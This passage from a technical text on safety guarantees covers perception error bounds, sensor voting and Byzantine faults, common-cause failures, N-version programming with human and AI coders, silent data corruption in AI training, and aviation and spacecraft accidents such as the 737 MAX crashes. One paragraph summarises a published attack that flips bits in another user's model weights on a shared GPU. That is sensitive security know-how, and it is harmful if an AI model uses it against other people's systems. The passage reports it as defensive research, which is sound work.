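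Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns measured errors into a bound with a known failure rate. For example, an engineer measures the error on 99 new images and takes the 95th smallest as the bound. For another image from the same source, the probability that the error exceeds the bound is at most 5%. At ten images a second, this still allows one bad estimate every two seconds on average. Fulton and Platzer insisted that a proof must cover disturbances with a probability of 5%, and the same reasoning applies to a 5% chance of exceeding the bound. To reduce the failure rate to one in a million, the engineer would need at least 999,999 calibration images. The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, for instance when the system is calibrated in summer and then used in fog.

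### Two experiments with learned perception

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a perception contract, which assigns to each true state a set of readings that the perception software may produce. The contract must satisfy conformance, which means that the software's readings always fall within the set, and correctness, which means that the controller keeps the car safe whichever reading from the set it receives.

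On the road, the car has only the sensor reading, not its true state, so the researchers invert the contract. They trained a network on 5,000 pairs of readings and true states to estimate which states could have produced a given reading. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of those states. The researchers prove that this keeps the car safe if conformance holds.

The researchers tested their correction on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With the perception networks YOLOv8 and LaneNet, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs (73%) safe, and journeys were only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers deliberately chose severe fog and rain, so 45 failures in 54 runs is not a typical rate.

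In all 12 runs that still failed, the true state had fallen outside the estimated set. The theorem requires the set to contain the true state 100% of the time, but on test data it did so 91.2% of the time. At that rate, a guard that ran ten times a second would receive a reading outside the contract almost once a second on average. The 73% is therefore an experimental result, not a guarantee.

In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) widen the margin when the input is unfamiliar. A separate method gives each input an uncertainty score, and the margin is that score multiplied by the largest ratio of error to score in the calibration data, excluding outliers. They trained the perception network of a simulated race car on small round obstacles, then tested it on large squares, triangles and stars. With a guard that trusted the network's estimates, the car had no collisions in 1,000 runs with round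 obstacles but collided in 18% of runs with the new shapes. For a four-legged robot, the collision rate rose from 2% to 97% in simulated fog with a new obstacle.

The adaptive margin eliminated collisions in the unfamiliar conditions for both machines. The drawback was that the race car sometimes got stuck, in 3.9% of runs with one method of computing the score and 66.3% with another.

These results are weaker than the zero collision counts make them appear. The comparison guard had no margin, so the experiment does not show that an adaptive margin works better than a fixed one. For the method that rarely got stuck, the margin was large enough to contain the true distance only 21% of the time, so a valid error bound cannot explain the lack of collisions. Zero collisions in 1,000 runs is also consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%.

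A car could also act to get better information, for example by edging forward to see past a parked van. Most control methods with guarantees cannot do this. According to *VISION-SLS* (2026), they mainly handle linear systems with few variables, or they treat estimation and control as separate problems.

### Broken sensors and inadequate ones

Two standards for road vehicles cover different reasons a sensor may exceed its error bound. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a radar with a failed circuit. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation, such as an intact camera in thick fog. The failures in Miao and colleagues' experiment fall under ISO 21448 because the simulated camera was never broken.

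The braking theorem stops applying in either case, but the distinction affects the remedy. A self-test can find a failed circuit, but a camera in fog passes every self-test, so engineers have to discover the conditions in which the camera is inadequate, and then improve it or keep the car out of those conditions. If Δ = 5 m holds only in clear weather, clear weather becomes another domain assumption.

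Research gives limited help with finding those conditions. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others, notes that work on robust vision often studies small artificial changes to an image, whereas cameras in use must handle rain and fog. It also says that monitors are limited because the true answer is not available while a system is running.

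### Tool replies as sensor readings

The guard on an AI agent that works through software also depends on readings, though the agent may have no camera. When the agent pays an invoice, the guard's reading is the payment tool's reply, and the true state is the account balance. A reply of "request accepted" may mean only that the message arrived.

Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, tested what happens when replies are ambiguous. Language models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-4 families had to make two, four or six updates through a simulated service, each of which had to take effect exactly once. The service sometimes did nothing on a first attempt but sent the same acknowledgment as for a successful update. A control program, the harness, decided how to carry out each update the model proposed. The researchers ran each of four versions of the harness 450 times. The model's proposals followed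 the task's rules in 428 of the 450 runs.

The full harness could read the record back after each update. It found that 85 of 1,710 updates (5%) had silently failed, repeated them, and completed and verified all 428 tasks. A version that received only acknowledgments completed 410 tasks but could not certify any of them, because it could not distinguish them from the 18 it had left incomplete. The figure of 18 is a poor guide to how often tasks would be left incomplete, because the two versions cannot have had the same failures. Without repeats, the 85 silent failures in the full harness would have left at least 22 tasks incomplete.

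More caution would not have helped the version without the check. After an acknowledgment, the update may have succeeded or failed. If it failed, the harness should repeat it rather than move on, but if it succeeded, repeating it would apply it twice, like paying an invoice twice. Only waiting is safe in both cases, but a harness that keeps waiting never finishes. It needs another reading or a better tool. For example, if every request carries a unique number and the service ignores duplicates, the harness can safely repeat a request in either case.

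Even an accurate report that a task is complete doesn't show how the system completed it. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected faults, such as delayed commands and objects released too early, into simulated robots. In 82 runs the robot completed its task despite a safety violation, so a guard that took completion as a sign of safety would have misjudged all 82.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

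In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a faulty sensor on each aircraft repeatedly triggered software called MCAS. MCAS automatically tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. It relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

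On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 21° too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down in normal flight. Each time the pilots trimmed it back up, MCAS activated again after five seconds, and this happened more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor jumped to about 75° soon after take-off, while the right one read about 15°. All 157 people on board died. Investigators also found other causes, including manuals that did not tell pilots about MCAS.

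As with the Airbus in Warsaw, the software did what its designers had specified, so proving it correct would not have helped. Adding a margin for sensor error would not have worked either, because an airliner's wing stalls at an angle of very roughly 15°, and software that allowed for an error of 21° would have acted only long after a stall.

The braking guard can always brake, which is safe in every state that its model allows. MCAS had no action that was always safe, because pushing the nose down helps near a stall but is dangerous near the ground. In November 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesign that makes the command weak enough to be tolerable in both situations. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. It also does not act if the two sensors' readings differ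 by more than 5.5°.

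## Redundant sensors and the faults they share

The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, which is enough to reveal a fault but not to locate it. If one distance sensor on the braking car reads 30 m and another reads 60 m, at least one of them is wrong, but the guard cannot determine which. A third sensor can identify the faulty one, provided that only one of the three is faulty. The braking proof then has to assume that at least two of the three sensors are within 5 m of the truth, instead of assuming this of one particular sensor. Whether the new assumption holds depends on how the sensors fail together.

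### Voting on the readings

A median voter sorts the readings and uses the middle one. Suppose the obstacle is 30 m away and the car has three sensors, each accurate to within 5 m when it works. One has frozen at 60 m, and the others read 28 m and 33 m. The median is 33 m, which is within the 5 m bound, while the average would be about 40 m, an error of about 10 m.

In general, 2f + 1 sensors can tolerate f faulty ones if the system uses the median reading. The median and the f readings below it make f + 1 readings, so at least one of them comes from a working sensor. The same holds for the median and the f readings above it. The median therefore lies between two readings from working sensors, and since both are within Δ of the true value, the median is too. With only 2f sensors, this can fail. If two of four sensors read 30 m and the other two read 60 m, either pair could be faulty.

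The braking guard could also use the smallest reading. Only readings that are too long are dangerous, so the smallest is safe as long as one sensor works. But a single sensor stuck at zero would stop the car permanently. The median is the better choice when errors in both directions do harm, as they did with MCAS.

Interval fusion, which Keith Marzullo published in 1990, also uses the error bounds. Each reading becomes an interval that contains the true value if the sensor works. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. The method therefore returns the range from the smallest to the largest point that lies in at least n − f intervals.

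Suppose three sensors give [26, 30], [27, 31] and [40, 44], and at most one is faulty. The true distance must lie in at least two of the intervals. Only the first two overlap, so the fused interval is [27, 30], and the guard can use 27 m without subtracting a further margin. If no two intervals overlapped, more than one sensor must have failed. A faulty sensor can still widen the fused interval a little. If the third interval were [23, 27], the fused interval would be [26, 30], which still contains the true distance but reduces the distance the guard can use from 27 m to 26 m.

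Designers often add a rule that ignores any sensor whose reading is too far from the voter's last output. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* explains how this rule can make computers disagree about which sensors to use when each runs its own voter and they sample the sensors at slightly different moments. Suppose the limit is 6 m, the outer sensors read 24.5 m and 35.5 m, and the middle one varies between 29 m and 31 m. A computer that last sampled 31 m ignores the lowest sensor, while one that sampled 29 m ignores the highest. The two computers may go on using different sensors indefinitely, even though every sensor works.

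### When computers receive different values

A faulty component may also send different values to different computers, which engineers call a Byzantine fault. Tolerating such a fault requires more redundancy than median voting does.

Suppose a sensor unit tells computers A and B whether the road is clear, and the computers exchange the values they received so that they act alike. A receives "clear" from the unit, but B reports that it received "blocked". If B is faulty, A should go with the unit and treat the road as clear. If instead the unit is faulty and sent conflicting values, B has received "blocked" from the unit and "clear" from A. By the same reasoning, B goes with the unit and treats the road as blocked, so the two computers act differently. A receives the same messages in both cases, so no rule can make it act correctly in both.

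A third computer, C, solves the problem. All three computers send one another the value they received from the unit, and each takes the majority of the three values. If the unit is faulty, the computers all have the same three values and reach the same result. If one computer is faulty, each of the other two still has the correct value twice. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that tolerating f Byzantine faults takes at least 3f + 1 participants, unless messages carry unforgeable signatures. For one fault, that means four participants, here the unit and the three computers.

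Such a fault interrupted preparations for the Space Shuttle mission STS-124. On 13 May 2008, during fuelling, one of the shuttle's four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the others, and the launch team had to stop the countdown. While engineers looked for the cause, the remaining two began to disagree with each other, so no two computers agreed.

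According to NASA, the shuttle's computers were all healthy, but a diode had cracked in a unit that relays data to them, weakening some of the bits in its signal. The computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, so the least sensitive one lost the weak bits first, and the others followed as the crack widened. A majority vote would have identified a healthy computer as faulty. NASA considers four computers enough to tolerate this fault, but the shuttle's algorithms for handling disagreement had not been designed for it. Years earlier, a technician had split the computers two against two by fitting the wrong resistors to a laboratory data bus. Bergin (2008) reported in *STS-124* that NASA had removed the faulty unit but still had to retest the computers before the launch.

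### Recovering the state despite corrupted sensors

Voting works on sensors that measure the same quantity. Many machines instead have sensors for different quantities, linked by the equations of motion. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, determine how many corrupted sensors such a system can tolerate. Leaving out control inputs, their model is

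x(t + 1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

x is the state, which for the car is its distance and speed, and y is the list of sensor readings. A describes how the state changes in one step, and C describes what each sensor measures. e is the attacker's contribution, which is zero for an uncorrupted sensor and can take any value for a corrupted one. The defender knows A and C but not which sensors are corrupted.

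A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state. Fawzi and colleagues prove, in effect, that the state can be recovered despite any q corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

The factor of two arises because an attacker who corrupts half the sensors that distinguish two states can make both states give the same readings. Suppose only 2q sensors can distinguish state a from state b. When the true state is a, the attacker can make q of those sensors give the readings for b. When the true state is b, the attacker can make the other q give the readings for a. The full set of readings is the same in both cases, so no method can tell which state is real. If every two states differ on more than 2q sensors, corrupting q sensors cannot make two states give the same readings. The defender can then recover the state by finding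 the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the readings. That search can take impractically long, so Fawzi and colleagues also give a faster method, which may tolerate fewer corrupted sensors.

Having more sensors does not always let a system tolerate more corrupted ones. A car with two distance sensors and ten speed sensors cannot tolerate one corrupted distance sensor, because the speed sensors alone cannot determine the distance. A car with three distance sensors and no others can tolerate one corrupted sensor, because any single distance sensor also gives the speed after two readings. No system can tolerate the corruption of half or more of its sensors.

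By the theorem, a vehicle needs three independent sources of position to recover its position when one is false, such as satellites, radio beacons on the ground and camera images matched to a map. Two sources are enough to detect that something is wrong. Three satellite receivers are not independent sources, because a falsified signal can reach all of them and they may fail together. Wheel sensors and accelerometers measure motion, so they cannot reveal a constant shift in the reported position. Cryptographic authentication also helps by making the satellite signal harder to forge.

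This model leaves out the ordinary errors of real sensors. A defender who allows for them has to accept small disagreements, and a small enough falsification will pass as one. The model also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout.

### The arithmetic of common causes

Each of these methods works only if no more than a stated number of sensors fail at once. Engineers often support that assumption by multiplying probabilities. Suppose each of three sensors fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and a self-test finds and clears single failures every hour. There are three pairs of sensors, and both members of a given pair fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁸. Double failures therefore occur about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, or once in 33 million hours.

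Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables all three. These common-cause failures occur at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in 200,000 hours, which is about 170 times the rate of independent double failures. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would have two common-cause failures a year. If all failures were independent, the fleet would have one double failure in about 80 years.

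The 5% is only an illustration, but common causes dominate for a wide range of values. The table gives the hourly rate of failures that defeat a median vote.

| Design | Independent failures | Common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Three sensors, 5% common | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Five sensors, 5% common | 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three sensors, each ten times as reliable, 5% common | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
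| Three sensors, 1% common | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |

Adding two sensors achieves almost nothing here. With three sensors, the share of failures with a common cause would have to fall below 0.03% before independent failures became the larger problem. Using different kinds of sensors and giving them separate power supplies usually helps more. For example, radar could be added to a car whose three identical cameras would all fail in the same fog.

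The three channels of the central computers on the Russian segment of the International Space Station were all vulnerable to the same power failure. In June 2007, all three lost secondary power, and with it the ability to control the segment, according to an internal NASA report quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station*.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities for individual components, then ignore the risk because the product is tiny. They say that accepting these figures without checking them, especially when they come from a component's manufacturer, gives "a false sense of control".

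### Programs that make the same mistakes

Running three copies of a faulty program is no help, because all three fail on the same inputs. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification and the system takes a majority vote. Designers hope that different people will make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's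 *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs on which at least two programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision they gave different results in borderline cases. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0° and forgot 180°. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused them. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Their experiment used a single small program, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

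Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the same specification to 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen, and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the main run of a million tests, 27 of these programs never failed. However, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

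Most of the errors came from the test for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the AI-written programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), that circle has a radius of 4.25, though a circle of radius 2 contains all three. Changing the programming language or the AI model did not reliably prevent the error. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

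Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found an average of 131 failures per group, compared with 387 per single program. The comparison overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173. Voting suppresses the errors of one bad program well, but it cannot correct a mistake that two of the three share.

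Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. At a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a computer would run for about 114,000 years on average before failing once.

### Perpignan, 2008

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. Two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen at nearly the same value.

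The airline was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew were carrying out agreed checks. David and Sartorius, who worked for the French accident investigation bureau BEA, describe the cause of the sensor fault in *Hands across the sea* (2011). Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the newly painted aircraft without covering the sensors, and water got into two of them. The water froze during the cruise. The official findings, which Albright reproduces, put the blocked readings at 4.2° and 3.8°. The monitoring system gave the crew no warning. A check that allows readings to differ by up to 5.5°, like the one in the redesigned MCAS, would not have caught the fault either, because the two readings were only 0.4° apart.

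One of the checks was to slow down until the software intervened to prevent a stall. Airbus's programme for such flights sets this test at 14,000 ft, but the crew improvised it during the approach, at about 4,000 ft or lower. They waited for the software to intervene, but it could not, because it depended on sensors stuck at the cruise angle. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, so the third sensor was working. The captain applied full thrust. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal tail to its full nose-up position, and nobody corrected it by hand. The nose rose to 57° and the crew lost control. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

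The working sensor did not help because of how the flight-control computers choose between sensors. According to BFU (2015), an interim report by the German accident investigation bureau on a related Airbus A321, the computers reject a sensor that is too far from the mean of all three, and as long as sensors 1 and 2 pass this check, they use only those two. Suppose two sensors are frozen at 4° and the third correctly reads 16°. The mean is 8°, which is 4° from the frozen sensors and 8° from the correct one, so if the computers reject any sensor, it will be the correct one. Taking the median of the three readings would also give the wrong value, 4°.

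A different kind of evidence did reveal the fault near Perpignan. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel used. When the two estimates diverged, a message to check the weight appeared on a cockpit display, but the crew did not notice it.

The A321 had a similar fault over Spain in November 2014, but with the opposite effect. During the climb, two sensors froze at about 4.5°, and the computers rejected the third, which was correct. The angle at which stall protection activates decreases as an aircraft flies faster. Once it had dropped to 4.2°, the software pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was not close to stalling. The aircraft was descending at about 4,000 ft per minute when the commander pulled the stick all the way back and stopped the descent. Technicians on the ground worked out from the transmitted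 readings that two sensors had probably frozen. On their advice, the crew switched off one of the frozen channels, which deactivated the protection, and the aircraft landed safely with 109 people on board. A month later, Airbus recommended that crews with this problem turn off two of the three channels.

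## Corrupt data, parameters and memory

Extra sensors protect only the guard's measurements. The guard also depends on data it did not measure, such as the constants b and ε, a map, a table of permissions, or the numerical weights that a perception network learned in training, and on intermediate results that its program keeps in memory. The braking proof assumes that all of these are correct.

### Damaged data and false data

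Data are damaged when their bits differ from those originally stored, or from those a working processor would have produced. Data are false when the bits are intact but the value is wrong. A map is damaged if a disk fault changes a speed limit from 30 to 94, and false if it still shows a junction as it was before last month's roadworks.

A computer can detect damaged data by comparing the bits with a copy or summary of the originals. False data pass this check because the originals were already wrong. Detecting them requires comparing them with something else, such as a physical limit or a measurement.

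Suppose the guard's memory holds 80 for b, although the brakes deliver 8 m/s². The threshold at 20 m/s falls from 27 m to 2 + 400/160 = 4.5 m. A car 4.5 m from the obstacle gets another cycle, starts to brake at 2.5 m and hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 8 × 2.5) = √360 ≈ 19 m/s,

or about 68 km/h.

The 80 is probably false data. An engineer may have typed an extra zero, or a file may give braking in tenths of a m/s² while the guard expects whole units. Bit damage is a less likely explanation, because 8 (0001000 in binary) and 80 (1010000) differ in three bits. But a single flipped bit can turn 8 into 72 (1001000), which leads to a crash almost as fast as the one with 80.

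Programs often store such constants in floating point, with one bit for the sign, some for an exponent and the rest for a fraction. Flipping exponent bit j (counting from 0) from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *TrainSDC*). The table applies single flips to a stored value of 8, for a car that reaches the threshold at 20 m/s.

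| Flipped bit | Stored b | Threshold (m) | Speed at the obstacle (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| Third bit of the fraction | 9 | 24.2 | 6.7 |
| Exponent bit 0 | 16 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Exponent bit 1 | 2 | 102.0 | 0.0 |
| Exponent bit 2 | 128 | 3.6 | 19.4 |
| Sign | −8 | −23.0 | 20.0 |

If the threshold is negative, the guard never brakes. Only bit flips that lower b without changing its sign are safe, and six of the eight possible exponent flips raise b.

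### Detecting damage

A checksum is a short number that a program computes from the data and stores with them. The program later recomputes it and compares the two results. If the guard's settings are b = 8 m/s², ε = 100 ms and Δ = 5 m, a simple checksum is their sum, 113. If the 8 turns into 72, the new sum is 177, and the program detects the damage because the sums don't match. A plain sum misses errors that cancel out, so engineers usually prefer a cyclic redundancy check, which also depends on each bit's position.

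Error-correcting memory can repair damage as well as detect it. It adds check bits, each chosen so that a certain group of positions contains an even number of ones. A small version protects four data bits with three check bits, which go in positions 1, 2 and 4. The number 8, or 1000, becomes 1110000, and the groups are:

- Check 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Check 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Check 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

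If position 6 flips, the data bits read 1010, or 10 in decimal. Checks 2 and 4 now each cover an odd number of ones, and 2 + 4 = 6 gives the position to flip back. Server memory typically has 8 check bits for every 64 data bits, enough to correct any single flip and detect any two. Three flips in the same 64 bits may go undetected or cause a wrong correction.

Duplicate execution means running a calculation twice and comparing the results. A digital signature is a number that the sender computes from the data and a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature for altered data.

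| Method | A stored bit flips | An attacker edits the file | The processor miscalculates | The value was false from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | detects | misses, if the attacker updates the checksum | misses | misses |
| Error-correcting memory | corrects one flip, detects two | misses | misses | misses |
| Duplicate execution | misses, if both runs read the same copy | misses | detects, unless both runs make the same error | misses |
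| Digital signature | detects | detects | misses | misses |

Timing matters too. If the guard verifies a signature on its settings only at start-up, a bit that flips an hour later goes unnoticed.

Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes a way to keep checking. Daniels helped develop the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. When one copy disagreed, the program could restore it from another. Daniels does not spell this out, but the inversion would also expose a fault that set all three copies to zero, because the copies would then disagree.

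### Processors that silently compute wrong results

Error-correcting memory does not fix bit flips inside the processor, as Daniels points out, or arithmetic errors from a defective circuit. Engineers call it silent data corruption when hardware produces a wrong result without an error signal. The best recent measurements come from AI training, which runs thousands of chips for weeks. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training to silent corruption, and Google estimated that it had one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

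Both figures appear in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), in which Ma, Pei and colleagues also studied the effects directly. They obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption, paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. They used a compiler that fixed the order of every operation to rule out rounding differences, so any difference within a pair was a hardware error.

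On the worst faulty machine, nearly 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while on others the rate was far below one in a trillion. Developers normally follow training through the loss, a measure of the model's error. During pretraining, the loss on the faulty machines was almost identical to that on the healthy ones, even though the models' weights grew increasingly different.

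Much of that drift was harmless. Ma and colleagues also trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks, and most of the models from faulty machines scored about as well as the one from a healthy machine. Their answers differed from that model's by no more than reshuffling the training data would cause. But one faulty machine caused a sudden jump in the loss near the end of training, and its model scored 0% on a task where the healthy machine's model scored 91%. Since all 15 faulty machines had already failed a test, the experiment doesn't show how common such faults are in ordinary hardware.

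A chip can also pass its tests on installation and fail later. Some of the 15 machines were healthy at first and began to fail the provider's tests only after use in training. Ma and colleagues explain that silent corruption in large training runs usually comes from hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough stress over the hardware's life. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a run in which developers traced occasional jumps in the loss to a single faulty graphics processor (GPU).

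A checksum can detect errors in a large calculation with little extra computation. For example, a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has column sums (4, 6). Multiplying the rows by (5, 6) gives 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Multiplying the column sums by (5, 6) also gives 20 + 36 = 56, and a mismatch would reveal an error. Ma and colleagues found this method unreliable on the faulty machines and concluded that recomputation may be the best option.

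Recomputing everything roughly doubles the work. Xia and colleagues instead repeat only the step in a language model that determines which earlier words each word draws on, because errors there are hard to detect later. Faults in this step changed the loss only slightly at first but caused the largest lasting changes. For the other calculations, they monitor the size of the results and scale the numbers so that a flipped bit tends to shrink a value instead of inflating it. In tests on two small models with simulated faults, training stayed close to normal and took 1.65% to 6.76% longer.

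Those tests covered only temporary faults, which are unlikely to produce the same error twice. A GPU with a lasting defect may repeat its error, so that both runs give the same wrong answer. Ma and colleagues suggest using a spare machine to repeat part of the other machines' work, which would expose a chip that is consistently wrong. Simulated faults can also be too simple. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), based on more than three million hours of GPU simulation, reports that single-bit flips are a minority of bit-flip errors.

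### Flipped bits in model weights

A model's weights can also become corrupted after training. Most weights are smaller than 1, so the highest bit of their exponent is 0. In the common 16-bit and 32-bit formats, flipping that bit multiplies the weight by at least 65,536, and that weight can then outweigh everything else in its layer.

Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto showed in 2025 that an attacker who shares a graphics card with another user can flip bits in that user's model. The attack works by using some memory cells so heavily that they electrically disturb their neighbours. On an Nvidia A6000 card, one flipped bit cut the accuracy of an image classifier from about 80% to 0.1%. The card's error-correcting mode, which is off by default, repairs single flips but can slow a model by up to 10%. A signature on the weights file would not detect the flip,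 because it occurs after the computer has loaded the file.

A guard that assumes nothing about the AI component still works when that component's weights are damaged. But it can fail if a perception network that supplies its distance reading is damaged, because engineers measured the error bound Δ with that network's original weights.

### Why proofs leave these events out

Proofs about programs rely on the rule that a variable keeps its value until the program assigns a new one. The braking proof needs this rule because b must be the same number in every cycle. A failing chip or a stray particle can change b without any assignment, and the mathematical model of the program doesn't include such a change. Likewise, a theorem about a neural network applies to one set of weights, and a flipped bit produces a different set.

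Engineers can include some faults in the model. Suppose the guard keeps three copies of b, and before each test it takes the majority value and writes it to all three. If at most one copy changes between tests, the other two still hold 8, so the majority is 8 and the damaged copy is repaired. By induction, every test uses the right value. This theorem covers single flips, but it assumes that no common cause damages two copies at once and that the processor computes the majority correctly.

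### The Airbus A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 ft in smooth air, with the autopilot on, when the nose of the Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down. The aircraft recovered after four or five seconds. It lost only about 100 ft, according to the US investigators' account reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025), but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

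The command had come from an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which moves control surfaces on the tail and wings. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The problem potentially affected around 6,000 A320-family aircraft. By 1 December, fewer than 100 still needed the modification, according to Airbus.

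The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required airlines to replace or modify every ELAC of version L104 before the aircraft's next flight, and install version L103+ instead. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, also permits other approved versions. EASA warns that, in the worst case, the fault could move the elevator enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength.

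The case for radiation rests on ruling out other causes. A flipped bit leaves no trace once the computer overwrites it, and according to New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026), engineers found no physical damage. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar physics and space weather research centre STCE, reports that Airbus tested other explanations on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled them out. STCE adds that no burst of solar particles occurred that day, and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible than radiation from the Sun. EASA's directive does not mention radiation and names an ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. The US investigators had not issued their final report by August 2026.

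The fix was to return to older software, although the suspected trigger was a particle striking the hardware. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025) quotes an alert to airlines in which Airbus attributes the weakness to the ELAC hardware combined with the L104 software. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function which the other computer did not cross-check, and that the program kept too few copies of critical data. A proof that assumed fault-free hardware could have held for both versions and revealed no difference between them.

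Flips become more frequent during solar storms. STCE cites an estimate that, at the peak of a storm on 11 November 2025, aircraft memory could have had about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte. At that rate, a 4-byte constant would flip about once in four million hours, and 10 kilobytes of critical data about once in 1,700 hours. Among 1,000 aircraft flying through such a storm, one would have a flip in those 10 kilobytes every hour or two. A guard with little data to protect is therefore less likely to be affected by a flip.

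### Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999

False data led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999. On its way to Mars, the spacecraft often fired small thrusters to control its rotation, and each firing also pushed it slightly off course. On the ground, a program written by the contractor, Lockheed Martin, calculated these pushes, and NASA's navigators used the results to work out the spacecraft's path.

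The specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote its results in pound-force seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 1. The navigators read the 1 as newton-seconds and underestimated every push by the same factor. They had planned for the orbiter to pass about 226 km above the surface of Mars, but it came within about 57 km, too deep in the atmosphere to survive.

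No bit in the file had changed, so a checksum would have matched. A digital signature would also have been valid, because it shows only that the holder of a key approved exactly those bits. If an engineer signs a settings file containing b = 80, the signature stops outsiders from planting a false value and shows who supplied the value, but 80 may still be wrong.

### Checking whether a value is plausible

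A range check rejects values outside stated limits. Few road cars can brake at more than about 10 m/s², so the guard could reject any b outside the range from 3 to 10. This would catch 80, 72 and most of the flips in the table. It would miss the flip that turns 8 into 9, which a checksum would catch, and a value of 8 on a wet road where the true value is 4. In a permission table, a range check cannot detect a "yes" that should be "no", because both are valid entries. It might also have missed the orbiter's error. If ordinary thruster firings vary in strength by more than a factor of 4.45, some of the false values would look like normal weak firings.

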